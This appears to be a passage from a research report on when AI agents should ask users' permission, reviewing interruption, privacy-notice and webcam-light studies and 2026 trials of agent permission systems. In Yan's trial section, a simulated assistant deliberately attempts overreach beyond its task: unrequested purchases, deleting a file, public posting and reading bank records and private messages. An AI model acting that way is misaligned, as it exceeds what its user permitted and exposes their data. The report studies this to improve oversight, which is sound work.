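V(0) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2r + V(0)) + 0.16 × (2 + r + V(1)),  so  V(0) = 2.2 + 0.75r
```

| Time to redo a step | Check after step one and at the end | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.95 |

Checking only at the end is faster when redoing a step takes one unit of time, and adding an earlier check is faster when redoing a step takes five. The two schedules take the same time at 3.2 units. The extra check saves time only when it stops the agent from building on a mistake, so it is worth adding when the wasted work would take long enough to repeat.

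### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The researchers varied the order and put the same kind of mistake at the same point in both versions. In one shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Each person also did a seventh run with no mistake, so they wouldn't expect one every time.

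Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to review. They also spent less time finding mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo work.

Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they made the task about 4.5% longer, because the early checks had found nothing wrong and the agent had little work to repeat.

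In a survey afterwards, 81% of participants preferred intermediate checks, 15% preferred checking at the end, and the rest had no preference. 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. One participant wanted frequent checks for elaborate tasks like planning a trip, but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can beat a single check at the end when an agent makes mistakes, but weaker evidence about everyday use. Six of each person's seven runs contained a mistake, so the 13.54% is a saving on tasks that go wrong. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks only add time. Participants also had no other work to do, and people are less likely to find a check disruptive if they are already watching the agent. In computer simulations, the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best schedules with randomly placed checks, but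 participants didn't try other intermediate schedules, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice the difference.

### When the mistake is a disclosure

The experiment measured task errors and produced no results on data access. A user who finds a wrong item in a shopping cart can remove it and lose only time. But if the agent sends a passport number to the wrong company, that company still has the number after the agent repeats the step correctly.

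*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that after any action with no exact inverse, an agent can at best compensate, and no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. A designer can reduce that cost only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by leaving irreversible steps until later.

In the two-step example, suppose step one chooses a hotel and step two sends it the traveller's passport number. In Zhou and colleagues' model, every step that follows a mistake is also wrong, so choosing the wrong hotel always leads to a wrong disclosure. If the traveller checks only at the end, the agent makes an average of 0.5 wrong disclosures per completed booking. An extra check after step one halves this to 0.25.

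Now suppose each wrong disclosure does a fixed, irreversible harm, H. If redoing a step takes one unit of time, the combined time and harm is 2.95 + 0.5H for checking only at the end and 3.5 + 0.25H for adding a check after step one. Checking only at the end was better when only time mattered, but the extra check is better once H exceeds 2.2 units, a little more than twice the time it takes to confirm.

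Even then, the remaining 0.25 wrong disclosures happen in step two, and both schedules check step two only after the agent has sent the number. To prevent them, the agent would have to show the traveller what it was about to send and to whom, and wait for an answer. The model doesn't include this option, because its checks cover only work the agent has already done. It also assumes the starting point is correct, so it allows no check before the first step. If an agent starts by opening a folder of passport scans, every check comes too late to prevent that access.

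This problem gets worse as agents become more accurate. At 99% accuracy per step, the model's best schedule for a 16-step task is a single check at the end, but the chance of at least one wrong step is still about 15%. That risk may be acceptable for image editing, but probably not for a task that includes sending medical records.

The model also assumes that a user who checks the work can always tell whether it is right. Participants could compare the agent's actions with screenshots, and a missing grocery item is easy to see. But an agent may complete a task and leave no visible sign that it accessed data the user didn't want it to. Muse gave the keyboard buyer the correct address, so a user checking whether the sale was going to plan might well have found nothing wrong.

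Zhou and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They recommend mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, and suggest adding money, emotional costs and other risks to the model. They also list privacy breaches among the harms that can follow when users stop paying attention. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) goes further by giving privacy its own cost, separate from the costs of interrupting users and undoing mistakes. It also forbids an agent to act on outside systems when it doesn't know whether it is authorised, so saving time can't justify an unauthorised disclosure. The agent can still ask for authorisation.

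Whether such a rule protects privacy depends on which actions it counts as high-stakes or irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always warrant approval. It classes reading files as reversible and says that this generally doesn't warrant approval. Reading a file doesn't change it, but it can irreversibly reduce the user's privacy, because a cloud agent's provider then has the contents.

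## Experiments on what an interruption costs

When an agent asks before opening a file, the user has to stop what they are doing to answer, and the agent has to wait for the answer. The test for a single prompt includes both the interruption and the wait in c, but reducing one often increases the other.

### Broken attention and idle time

Suppose a task takes an agent 20 minutes of work, and the agent stops three times for a prompt that the user must answer before it can continue. If the user answers each prompt after 10 minutes, the task takes 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 minutes, even though the user may have spent only 30 seconds answering. A user who watches the screen and answers each prompt in ten seconds gets the result after 20.5 minutes, but does nothing else in that time. A user who finishes writing a page before looking at the prompt keeps their concentration, but the agent is idle until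 they answer.

Most experiments measure how interruptions affect users' attention, including how long people need to find their place again. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University gave people a seven-step computer task and found that even a five-second interruption slowed the next step, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009). Much of this research is 10 to 24 years old and used news quizzes or phone calls as interruptions, so it is stronger evidence about people's attention than about AI agents.

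### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, had 36 people play a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy. Players moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each diplomat to safety at three different points. A round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. Each interruption was a small puzzle about matching colours or shapes, and it hid the game, which kept running. Everyone played with all four methods:

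| Method | How the puzzles arrived | A comparable privacy question |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The puzzle covered the game at once | A pop-up over whatever the user is doing |
| Negotiated | The screen flashed briefly, and the player chose when to open the puzzle | A notification the user opens when ready |
| Mediated | The program generally held puzzles back while several jumpers were on screen | A question the phone holds until its user seems free |
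| Scheduled | The program showed all waiting puzzles every 25 seconds | A list of questions once an hour |

Players saved the most diplomats with the negotiated method and the fewest with the scheduled one. They finished the puzzles soonest when interrupted immediately, but they also got more of them wrong than with any other method. The share of attempted puzzles they got wrong was significantly higher than with the scheduled method, but not significantly higher than with the others. McFarlane recommends negotiated interruption unless small differences in promptness are critical.

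Seventeen of the 36 players liked the negotiated method best, but nine ranked it third or last, so a single method won't suit everyone. Players left more puzzles undone when they could choose the moment than when the puzzles appeared immediately. An unsolved puzzle did no harm, but an unanswered privacy question either leaves the agent stuck or, if the agent treats silence as consent, means it sends the data.

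### Waiting for a break in the work

The mediated method depends on knowing when a person can spare attention. To find such moments, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where each step ended. The researchers expected interruptions to bother people least at the points most viewers marked.

In one experiment, 16 people corrected documents, summarised videos and searched for publications. An experimenter watched their screens from another computer and interrupted them with a full-screen news question, either at a moment expected to be good or bad or at a random one. In the editing task, a good moment came just after a correction and a bad one in the middle of it. Participants reported 49% more frustration at bad moments than at good ones. They also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted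 at a good moment. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, although the software recorded times only to the second.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, found that interruptions also affected accuracy. They divided 50 people into two equal groups and gave everyone the same short tasks, such as adding numbers or counting words. Both groups also had to answer questions about news stories and share prices, one group halfway through a task and the other between tasks.

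The group that got questions in the middle of tasks made errors in roughly two in ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group. They found the questions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task. Their anxiety rose by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80 over the session, compared with 6.3 points in the other group.

People in this group made extra errors even on tasks that weren't interrupted, about as many as on tasks that were. Bailey and Konstan suggest that participants were holding back some attention for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might ask a question at any moment could make its user less accurate even while it stays silent.

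Tasks with an interruption took 3% to 27% longer than the same group's uninterrupted tasks, not counting the interruption itself. Times did not differ significantly between the two groups. The average task took about 29 seconds without an interruption and 32 to 34 with one, so people needed only three to five seconds to find their place again.

Waiting for a break would not have taken long either. The uninterrupted tasks took 15 to 46 seconds on average, so a question that arrived halfway through would have been delayed by about 8 to 23 seconds. People answered the mid-task questions about 15% faster, perhaps because they wanted to get back to work, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Such haste would be a problem for a privacy prompt, which is meant to get a considered decision.

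### Speed, stress and the 23-minute figure

In a longer and more realistic task, interruptions did not slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager with a full inbox. Participants answered 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes.

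People took 22.8 minutes to finish without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time they spent with the supervisor. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. But they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose.

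Questions related to the task, about the personnel department, disrupted the work as much as unrelated questions about hot dogs for the company party. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a prompt is harmless because it concerns what the user is already doing. The results on speed and stress are less certain, because *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress.

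In an interview with Gallup, which The News & Advance dates to 2006, Gloria Mark said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and that they typically did about two other tasks first. This is the source of the popular claim that it takes about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The figure includes time spent on those other tasks, so it doesn't measure the time lost to answering a privacy prompt. If it did, c would be nearly 1,400 seconds, and the example prompt worth 54 seconds would be absurd.

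The data behind the 23-minute figure for returning to interrupted work probably comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a field study that followed 24 employees of an outsourcing company for more than 700 hours in total. The employees spent an average of 11 minutes and 4 seconds on one piece of work before they switched or something interrupted them. Two such stretches would fill about 22 of the 23 minutes, so the employees probably spent most of that time on other work and little of it regaining concentration.

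For short tasks, the three to five seconds from Bailey and Konstan's experiment are a better starting point. Adding ten seconds to read and answer the prompt brings c to about 14 seconds, still well below 54. Interruptions to complicated work can take up more time. One employee in the field study said that after an interruption they sometimes forgot what they had been testing and might test the same thing again.

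### Security messages at good and bad moments

An interruption can also make people worse at dealing with the message that interrupts them. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied this with messages much like an agent's permission prompts. The 24 participants first learned which permissions a browser extension could safely have, and were tested until they got every one right. They then had a few seconds to accept or reject each request. In one condition they had to remember a seven-digit code while they decided, and in another the request came after they had recalled the code.

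People went against their training on 22.9% of requests that came while they were remembering the code and on 8.8% of requests that came afterwards. With no code to remember, the rate was 7.4%, which was not significantly different from 8.8%. Everyone knew the rules, so getting a request while remembering the code made people worse at applying them.

For a more realistic test, the researchers recruited 856 people online to watch a 30-second video, summarise it and copy a confirmation code to another website. At one of nine moments, a message from Google Chrome appeared, offering to remove unwanted software. It stayed on the page without blocking anything until the person responded or left.

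| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| Just after the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| On switching to another website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
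| While copying the code | 87.2% |

The message during the video appeared after ten seconds. Delaying it another 20 seconds, until the video ended, raised the response rate from about 21% to 56%. If a user's chance of catching an unwanted request changed in the same proportion, a prompt that was worth 54 seconds when shown after the video would be worth only about 20 seconds when shown during it. People responded most when they had nothing to do but wait for the computer.

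Jenkins and colleagues attribute this to dual-task interference, in which people do worse at two tasks, even simple ones, when they attempt both at once. One theory is that the tasks share a limited mental capacity. Another is that some mental processes can serve only one task at a time, so the other task has to wait. Both theories predict that people will handle a message better once they have finished what they were doing.

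Brain scans from the laboratory experiment fit this explanation. The medial temporal lobe, a region involved in retrieving long-term memories, was less active when a request arrived while people were remembering the code. People with a larger drop in activity also tended to disregard their training more, but 24 people is a small sample for a link of this kind. The behavioural results are stronger evidence. *When Training Gets Trumped* (2016), by the same team, reports a similar pattern, with people following their security training 31% more at moments of low interference.

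The online experiment counted any click as a response, including "Dismiss", so it doesn't show how many people made a good decision. People who responded at the better moments did move the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers took as a sign of thought. A blocking prompt would get more responses than this message, because people can't continue without answering it. The laboratory results suggest that more of those answers would be wrong if the prompt appeared at a bad moment.

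### When the user has left the agent running

In most of these experiments, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, people sat at the screen that interrupted them, whereas someone who asks an agent to book a weekend away may have left the screen to cook dinner.

An agent may finish comparing hotels while the user is busy cooking, so a break in its work isn't necessarily a good time to interrupt. Even the first minute after handing over a task can be a bad time for a question, because the user may have just started something else. In *Autonomous agent as helper* (2006), Rudman and Zajicek had a researcher play an agent and interrupt 13 people soon after they had chosen a question to work on. The researcher told them that the other question might be quicker, and seven wished they hadn't heard it. Most said they had already committed to their choice. The study tested unsolicited advice on a pen-and-paper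 task, so it is only weak evidence about permission prompts, but it suggests asking before the user turns to something else.

An agent could try to work out when its user is free, as some participants in Apple's study suggested. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make good timing one of five principles for designing agents. They list the kinds of context that shape what a situation means to the user, including location, noise, social relationships and bodily signals such as heart rate, but have not yet tested their model. An agent that tracked all this to time a privacy question well might collect more sensitive data than the data it was asking about. The negotiated method doesn't require this tracking, because users already know whether they are busy.

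An absent user also has to switch twice, first to the agent's task and then back to their own. The laboratory questions made sense by themselves, but a user who last thought about the booking an hour ago needs context to understand "May I continue?" A prompt that names the data, the recipient and the reason takes longer to read, but the user doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

An agent's idle time grows quickly when the user isn't watching for prompts. Suppose the 20-minute task has prompts after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of work, and the user checks their phone every half hour. The agent gets its answers 30, 60 and 90 minutes after the start and finishes after 95. If it can put all three questions into the first prompt, it finishes after 45 minutes. If it can ask them before the user walks away, it finishes after 20 minutes plus the time the user takes to answer. Both alternatives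 require the agent to predict early on what data it will need, which it often can't do.

### Which delays are harmless

Jenkins and colleagues recommend delaying a message until a better moment only if it doesn't need immediate attention. The Chrome message could wait because the unwanted software was already on the computer, and 20 more seconds would make little difference. A browser's warning about an insecure connection needs immediate attention because the user is about to connect.

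An agent's privacy question can belong to either group, depending on what the agent does before asking it. Suppose an airline's form asks for a passport number while the user is on a call. If the agent leaves the form unsent until the call ends, the delay doesn't expose the number, though the fare may go up. If it sends the form and asks later, the question only tells the user about a disclosure that has already happened. To keep the number from its own provider too, a cloud agent has to wait before opening the passport scan. Likewise, a live alert can wait only if the agent pauses too.

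An agent can usually wait for a natural break to tell the user about something it has already shared, as long as the user can still act on it. A notice about the home address would have let Matt Robb cancel the visit if it had reached him at any time before the buyer set off. Reading it the next morning would have been more convenient, but by then it would have been too late to cancel.

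## Experiments that varied when a privacy notice appeared

The experiments above mostly used interruptions unrelated to personal data. Other researchers varied the timing of privacy notices, showing them before, during or after the event they described. They studied software installers, shopping sites, phone apps and webcams, where one person usually makes one decision at a time.

A post in Communications of the ACM describes a model in which a person must see a warning, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act on it. The timing studies measure four similar outcomes: whether people notice a message, remember it later, understand it, and do anything differently because of it. A notice can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. Losses at each step multiply, so if half of users notice an alert, half of those understand it and half of those act on it, the alert changes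 what one user in eight does.

### Before and after installing software

*Noticing Notice* (Good, Grossklags and colleagues, 2007) studied programs that people install even though the licence agreements disclose that they collect data or show adverts. The 222 participants, nearly all aged 25 or under, decided whether to install three unbranded programs: a weather service, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program. The installer was simulated and recorded every click.

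One group of 64 people got only the usual long licence. Two groups of about 80 also got a short summary of it, one group before installing each program and the other immediately afterwards, when they could still uninstall it. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked whether they would install each program. Someone who had kept a program but now said no counted as regretting it.

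| Program | Outcome | Licence only | Summary before | Summary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Kept it | 70.3% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| Weather service | Kept it and regretted it | 69% | 21% | 18% |
| Browser toolbar | Kept it | 90.6% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Browser toolbar | Kept it and regretted it | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| File sharing | Kept it | 85.9% | 30.8% | 23.8% |
| File sharing | Kept it and regretted it | 70% | 21% | 13% |

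The regret rows are shares of the whole group, calculated by multiplying the share who kept a program by the share of those who regretted it.

Both summaries greatly reduced unwanted installations, and their timing made little difference. The later summary did slightly better for all three programs, but with about 80 people in each group, gaps of three to eight points could easily be chance. The length of the text mattered far more than its timing. Everyone who uninstalled a program after reading the later summary had already clicked past a licence containing the same information.

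Timing did change how people read. People who installed the weather service after seeing the earlier summary spent an average of 3.4 seconds on that screen, while those who kept the service after seeing the later summary spent 14.5 seconds. People who turned the service down spent longer on the earlier summary (59.2 seconds) than on the later one (30.2 seconds). The other two programs showed the same pattern. People who saw the summary beforehand tended either to read it carefully and refuse or to click straight through it, while those who saw it afterwards took more time over it even when they kept the program.

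Good and colleagues suggest that people busy installing a program are too caught up in the steps to notice a warning. Once they have finished, they can take it in, but by then they may feel attached to the program. It is also possible that careful people both read more and refuse more. Even in the group with no summary, people who turned down the weather service spent longer on its opening screen (13.5 seconds) than people who installed it (1.9 seconds).

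About 70% of the people who installed the weather service after getting the summary beforehand later regretted it, saying they wouldn't install it. That is only about 16 people, but it means their clicks on "install" were poor evidence of what they wanted, like Matt Robb's click on "Allow Always".

The later summary could work as well as the earlier one because uninstalling a simulated program undid everything. A real program might have copied the user's contacts before it was uninstalled. To avoid this, Good and colleagues propose that the system only pretend to install a program, show the warning, and complete the installation if the user still wants it. An agent could similarly fill in an airline's form, show the traveller what it contains, and wait before submitting it. The traveller would then read the notice when the work seems finished but before the airline has received anything.

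### Before and after choosing a shop

Late notice has milder consequences on shopping sites, because a shopper can still go elsewhere. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, people bought items from sites that differed in price and privacy. The researchers used icons to show how well each site protected privacy, and varied where and when the icons appeared. Timing significantly affected how much extra people would pay to buy from a more private site.

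The timing mattered less for people willing to look at several sites. This makes sense because someone who compares three shops before paying has seen all three ratings by then, whether they were in the search results or on the sites. A shopper who buys from the first acceptable site never visits the others. People also paid more attention to the icons when they were buying something sensitive.

Tsai, Egelman and Cranor then put privacy ratings into the results of a working search engine. Over ten months they collected more than 15,000 queries from 460 people. Participants were more likely to visit sites with high ratings, even when they were near the bottom of the page. But sites with low ratings didn't get significantly more or fewer visits than sites with no rating.

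This is useful evidence about behaviour because people were doing their own searches over a long period. The ratings also appeared while people were still choosing, so following one took almost no effort. An agent that compares hotels usually makes that choice itself. To give the user the same benefit, it would have to show each site's data practices alongside the options or factor them into its ranking. If it mentions the hotel's data practices only after booking a non-refundable room, the traveller can't switch without losing money.

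### What people remember from an app notice

Another series of experiments, from 2015, tested how well people remembered a privacy notice. Participants installed and played a history quiz app, either on their phones or in an online simulation. Some saw the notice in the app store, and others saw it when the app started, while they were playing, or after they had finished. The researchers waited or gave people something else to do, then asked what the notice had said.

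People who saw the notice during the game remembered significantly more than people who saw it in the store. The researchers then tried other designs for the store notice, which improved recall, but not to the level of notices shown during the game. They concluded that people are unlikely to remember a notice that appears only in the store, even if it contains information they care about.

The researchers used memory as a sign of attention, so the results don't show whether anyone would have refused to install the app. A notice in the app store is better for that decision because the app hasn't collected anything yet. Players may remember a notice shown during the game for longer, but they see it after installing the app, and possibly after the app has sent data.

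A standing rule for an agent has the same weakness as the store notice. Someone who chooses "allow" for their inbox during setup decides early enough for the choice to protect them, but may have forgotten the details by the time the agent opens an email. A reminder during a later task could help them remember.

### Whether people notice a camera light

A laptop's webcam light is the simplest kind of live alert. It comes on while the camera is recording, doesn't stop anything, and works only if someone sees it. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people notice the light. The 98 participants were told that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. They read a passage, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk on a laptop, then took a paper test in front of it. During each part, the webcam recorded them for ten seconds with its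 blue light on.

The researchers asked people an open question about whether anything unexpected had happened, then gave them a list of possible events. They also checked the recordings to see who had looked at the camera.

| Measure | Working on the computer | Working on paper beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or camera without a hint | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light from a list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
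| Looked at the camera during the recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

The last two measures gave similar results, which makes the figure of about 45% more believable. The type of computer task made no significant difference, but whether people were using the screen mattered. Hardly anyone noticed the light while writing on paper, even though they were sitting in front of it.

Everyone who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within the first four seconds, and 72% of them looked immediately. Leaving a small, steady light on for longer might therefore alert few additional people. PrivWeb's highlight, which lasts about three seconds, is probably long enough for most users who would notice it, but someone who is looking away will miss it.

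People who noticed the light also didn't always understand it. Of the 44 who said a light had come on during the computer task, 20 didn't report that the webcam had been recording. Some of them may not have realised they could pick more than one answer, so this figure may overstate the confusion.

Portnoff and colleagues then tried a much more obvious signal on 81 new participants. For 44 of them, a large, see-through red camera blinked three times in the middle of the screen, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. The other 37 had only the blue light.

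| What people reported when given a list | Red camera on screen | Blue light only |
|---|---|---|
| The signal, while watching a video | 93.2% | 40.5% |
| The signal, while working on paper | 59.1% | 5.4% |
| That the webcam was recording, while watching a video | 25.0% | 37.8% |
| That the webcam was recording, while working on paper | 18.2% | 5.4% |

The red camera more than doubled the share of viewers who noticed something, but it did not significantly change how many knew they were being filmed. Some viewers described red arrows or flashing shapes. An agent's alert could fail in the same way if it shows a bright symbol but doesn't show which file the agent has open. The red camera differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these made people notice it.

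People who understand a signal may still see no reason to act on it. In an earlier online survey of 492 people, also by Portnoff and colleagues, 19 said their webcam light had come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them thought this was normal or put it down to human error. The other had a computer infected with ransomware and covered the lens with tape. When the researchers asked laboratory participants what they would do if their own webcam started recording unexpectedly, the most common answer was to cover it. This may be because they knew from the question that something was wrong, whereas people who see a light have to work that out themselves.

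An indicator can also leave out part of what a device collects. Testers at Consumer Reports found that many external webcams have a light that comes on when the camera is active but not when only the microphone is. Someone who trusts the light may assume that nobody is listening when it is off. An agent that signals when it takes screenshots, but not when it reads hidden page code, would falsely reassure its user in the same way.

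### Permission requests at launch and at the moment of use

Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, app developers have been able to choose whether an app asks for a permission when it starts or when the user taps a feature that needs it. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) examined popular Android apps and found 2,569 requests for sensitive permissions. Seventy percent appeared at launch, though the method probably overcounted these. Only 16% came with a reason, and about half of those reasons were only that the app needed the permission to work properly.

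Elbitar and colleagues then recruited 473 people online to use interactive mock-ups of 30 apps. Each person used four apps and worked towards a goal in each, such as starting a conference call. Two of the apps asked for a permission at launch, and two asked when they needed the data. One app in each pair also gave a reason. Participants said whether they would grant each request and how they felt about the decision.

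People were more likely to grant a request at the moment of use than at launch, whether or not the app gave a reason. A reason also made them more likely to agree, especially at launch. Asking at the moment of use made people feel better about their decisions only when the app gave no reason. The likely explanation is that people can see why an app needs the camera when they have just tapped a camera button, but not when they have just opened the app.

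*From Discovery to Decisions* (Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results as acceptance rates of about 92% for requests made at the moment of use with a reason, and about 74% for requests made at launch without one. The requests differed in both timing and explanation, so the 18-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

People may accept a request more often because they understand it and find it reasonable, or because they want to get on with the task they have just started, so a higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily better for the user. Elbitar and colleagues found that in some conditions where acceptance rose, people also reported feeling better informed and more in control. But people can feel informed and still be wrong. In a recent survey about telehealth apps, reading the data safety section in Google's app store often made participants more confident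 about what an app would do with their data, without necessarily making them more accurate. Riyadh and colleagues also cite research by Shen and colleagues in which only 6.1% of users accurately understood what Android's permission groups covered.

The participants weren't risking their own data either, because the apps were mock-ups and they were only asked what they would do. Real users also come to an app with expectations. Riyadh and colleagues interviewed 19 Android users in the United States and found that they often formed their choices about permissions long before the prompt appeared. For example, when friends or relatives had recommended an app, users' trust in those people could override hesitation about a request.

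In a large study by Cao and colleagues, which Riyadh and colleagues cite, people were twice as likely to refuse a permission they hadn't expected the app to need. This is a good reason to ask again when the context changes, even if the user has already allowed the same type of data. Under a standing rule like Robb's, the user wouldn't be asked again.

### What changes when an agent does the work

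Almost all of these experiments measured people's reactions to very few notices. Good and colleagues showed each person at most one summary per program before the final survey, and Elbitar and colleagues showed each person four requests. The agents in the PrivWeb tests encountered about twenty sensitive items in an average session. If each item made a red camera blink on the screen for ten seconds, the blinking would last more than three minutes. An agent that read all twenty items in one second could only show one signal for the whole batch, so the user would know that it had read something but not what.

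Browser extensions that report online trackers have had about as many events to report as an agent would. In a laboratory study of 24 people, a pop-up bubble led some participants to open the full list of trackers. Others missed the bubble because it disappeared, and the constant interruptions annoyed people. A running count on the extension's icon helped participants judge how concerned to be, although they didn't always see small details. An agent could show a count too, but it would need a separate alert for medical records, because twenty of them would produce the same number as twenty hotel preferences.

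A user who isn't watching is even less likely to catch a problem. The earlier example prompt was worth 54 seconds if users caught half of the unwanted requests. If a live alert reaches only 5% of users, the share who noticed the webcam light while working on paper, it is worth at most 5.4 seconds, even if all of them understand it and stop the agent in time. An alert on a laptop doesn't help someone cooking in another room unless it also reaches their phone or pauses the agent.

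"At the moment of use" also means something different for an agent. On a phone, the request follows the user's own tap, which largely explains why the app needs the data. An agent requests a passport scan because of a step it chose itself, perhaps twenty minutes after the user last looked at the task. *Informing Users* (2022), which examines notifications about sharing on social networks, argues that they are useful only when they are relevant to what the user is currently doing. By that standard, a request made just when the agent needs the data can still be badly timed for the user.

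When the user is absent, an agent's request may therefore be more like a phone permission request made when an app launches than one made after the user taps something. Giving a reason made the most difference for launch requests. A reason such as "The airline requires your passport number to issue this ticket" gives the traveller some of the context that a tap would have supplied. It also makes approval more likely, whether or not the airline needs the number yet, so the reason has to be accurate.

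## Trials of agents that ask in advance, at each action or only for sensitive data

An agent's permission system has to handle many requests, only some of which the task needs. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have built several such systems and tested them with people. The systems differ mainly in whether the user decides in advance, at each action, or only when the agent encounters particularly sensitive data.

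### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs by testing them on people who don't work in software. Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026 and analysed results from 113 of them. The study, including questionnaires, took them about 11 minutes on average. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, got its user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening.

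The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were needed for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned task. The assistant tried to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet and announce the trip in a public post. It also tried to read the user's recent bank transactions and private messages.

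The three groups supervised these actions in different ways:

- **Approve each action.** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A language model compared each action with the task. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. Yan generated these decisions before the trial, so everyone in this group got the same ones.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

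| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap, about 1.4 extra overreach actions per person, remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other two designs didn't block more overreach simply by blocking more actions overall.

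The rules removed seven prompts per person but saved only about 13 seconds, which could easily be chance. Judging from Yan's totals, people took about 31 seconds to set the rules and 98 seconds to answer prompts. If they reused the rules on another similar day, they would need only the 98 seconds, compared with 142 for someone approving each action. Yan also expects the savings to grow with use.

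People took eight to twelve seconds on average to answer each prompt, close to the ten seconds assumed in the earlier calculations. They took longest under model review, possibly only because the model had already handled the easy cases.

### Why the rules protected less

The 35 people in the standing-rules group set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a pre-action confirmation, so the user's protection depends on the answer they give then.

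This group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 prompted the user for a decision, and users approved 133 of them, about nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

A firmer rule would have worked well for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten participants chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". But participants didn't know what the assistant would try, and a ban can block useful actions in other categories. Someone who chose "never" for spending, for example, would have had no ride to the airport.

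Uncertainty doesn't explain all of the "ask" rules. Before the simulated day, participants said whether the assistant should act, ask or never act in two examples from each category. When someone's two answers differed, "ask" was a reasonable compromise, and people chose it in 53 of 66 cases. But when both answers were "act" or both were "never", people set the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

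People also approved some actions of a kind they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an example of the same kind of overreach but then set an "ask" rule. When prompted, participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. Yan's data don't show whether they reconsidered after seeing the details or clicked without much thought.

Some approvals were probably sensible. All 31 people in this group who got the prompt about calling the airport agreed to it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. The call counts as overreach only because the task didn't include it. The blocking rate therefore measures whether the assistant stayed within its task, which isn't quite the same as whether users got what they wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

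### Approving access to bank records and messages

The two attempts to read private data are closest to the choices users face about an agent's access to data. The table's last column, calculated from Yan's counts, covers everyone in the standing-rules group, including those who had already decided by setting a rule.

| Action | Approve each action: approved | Model review: approved | Standing rules: approved when asked | Standing rules: went ahead, whole group |
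|---|---|---|---|---|
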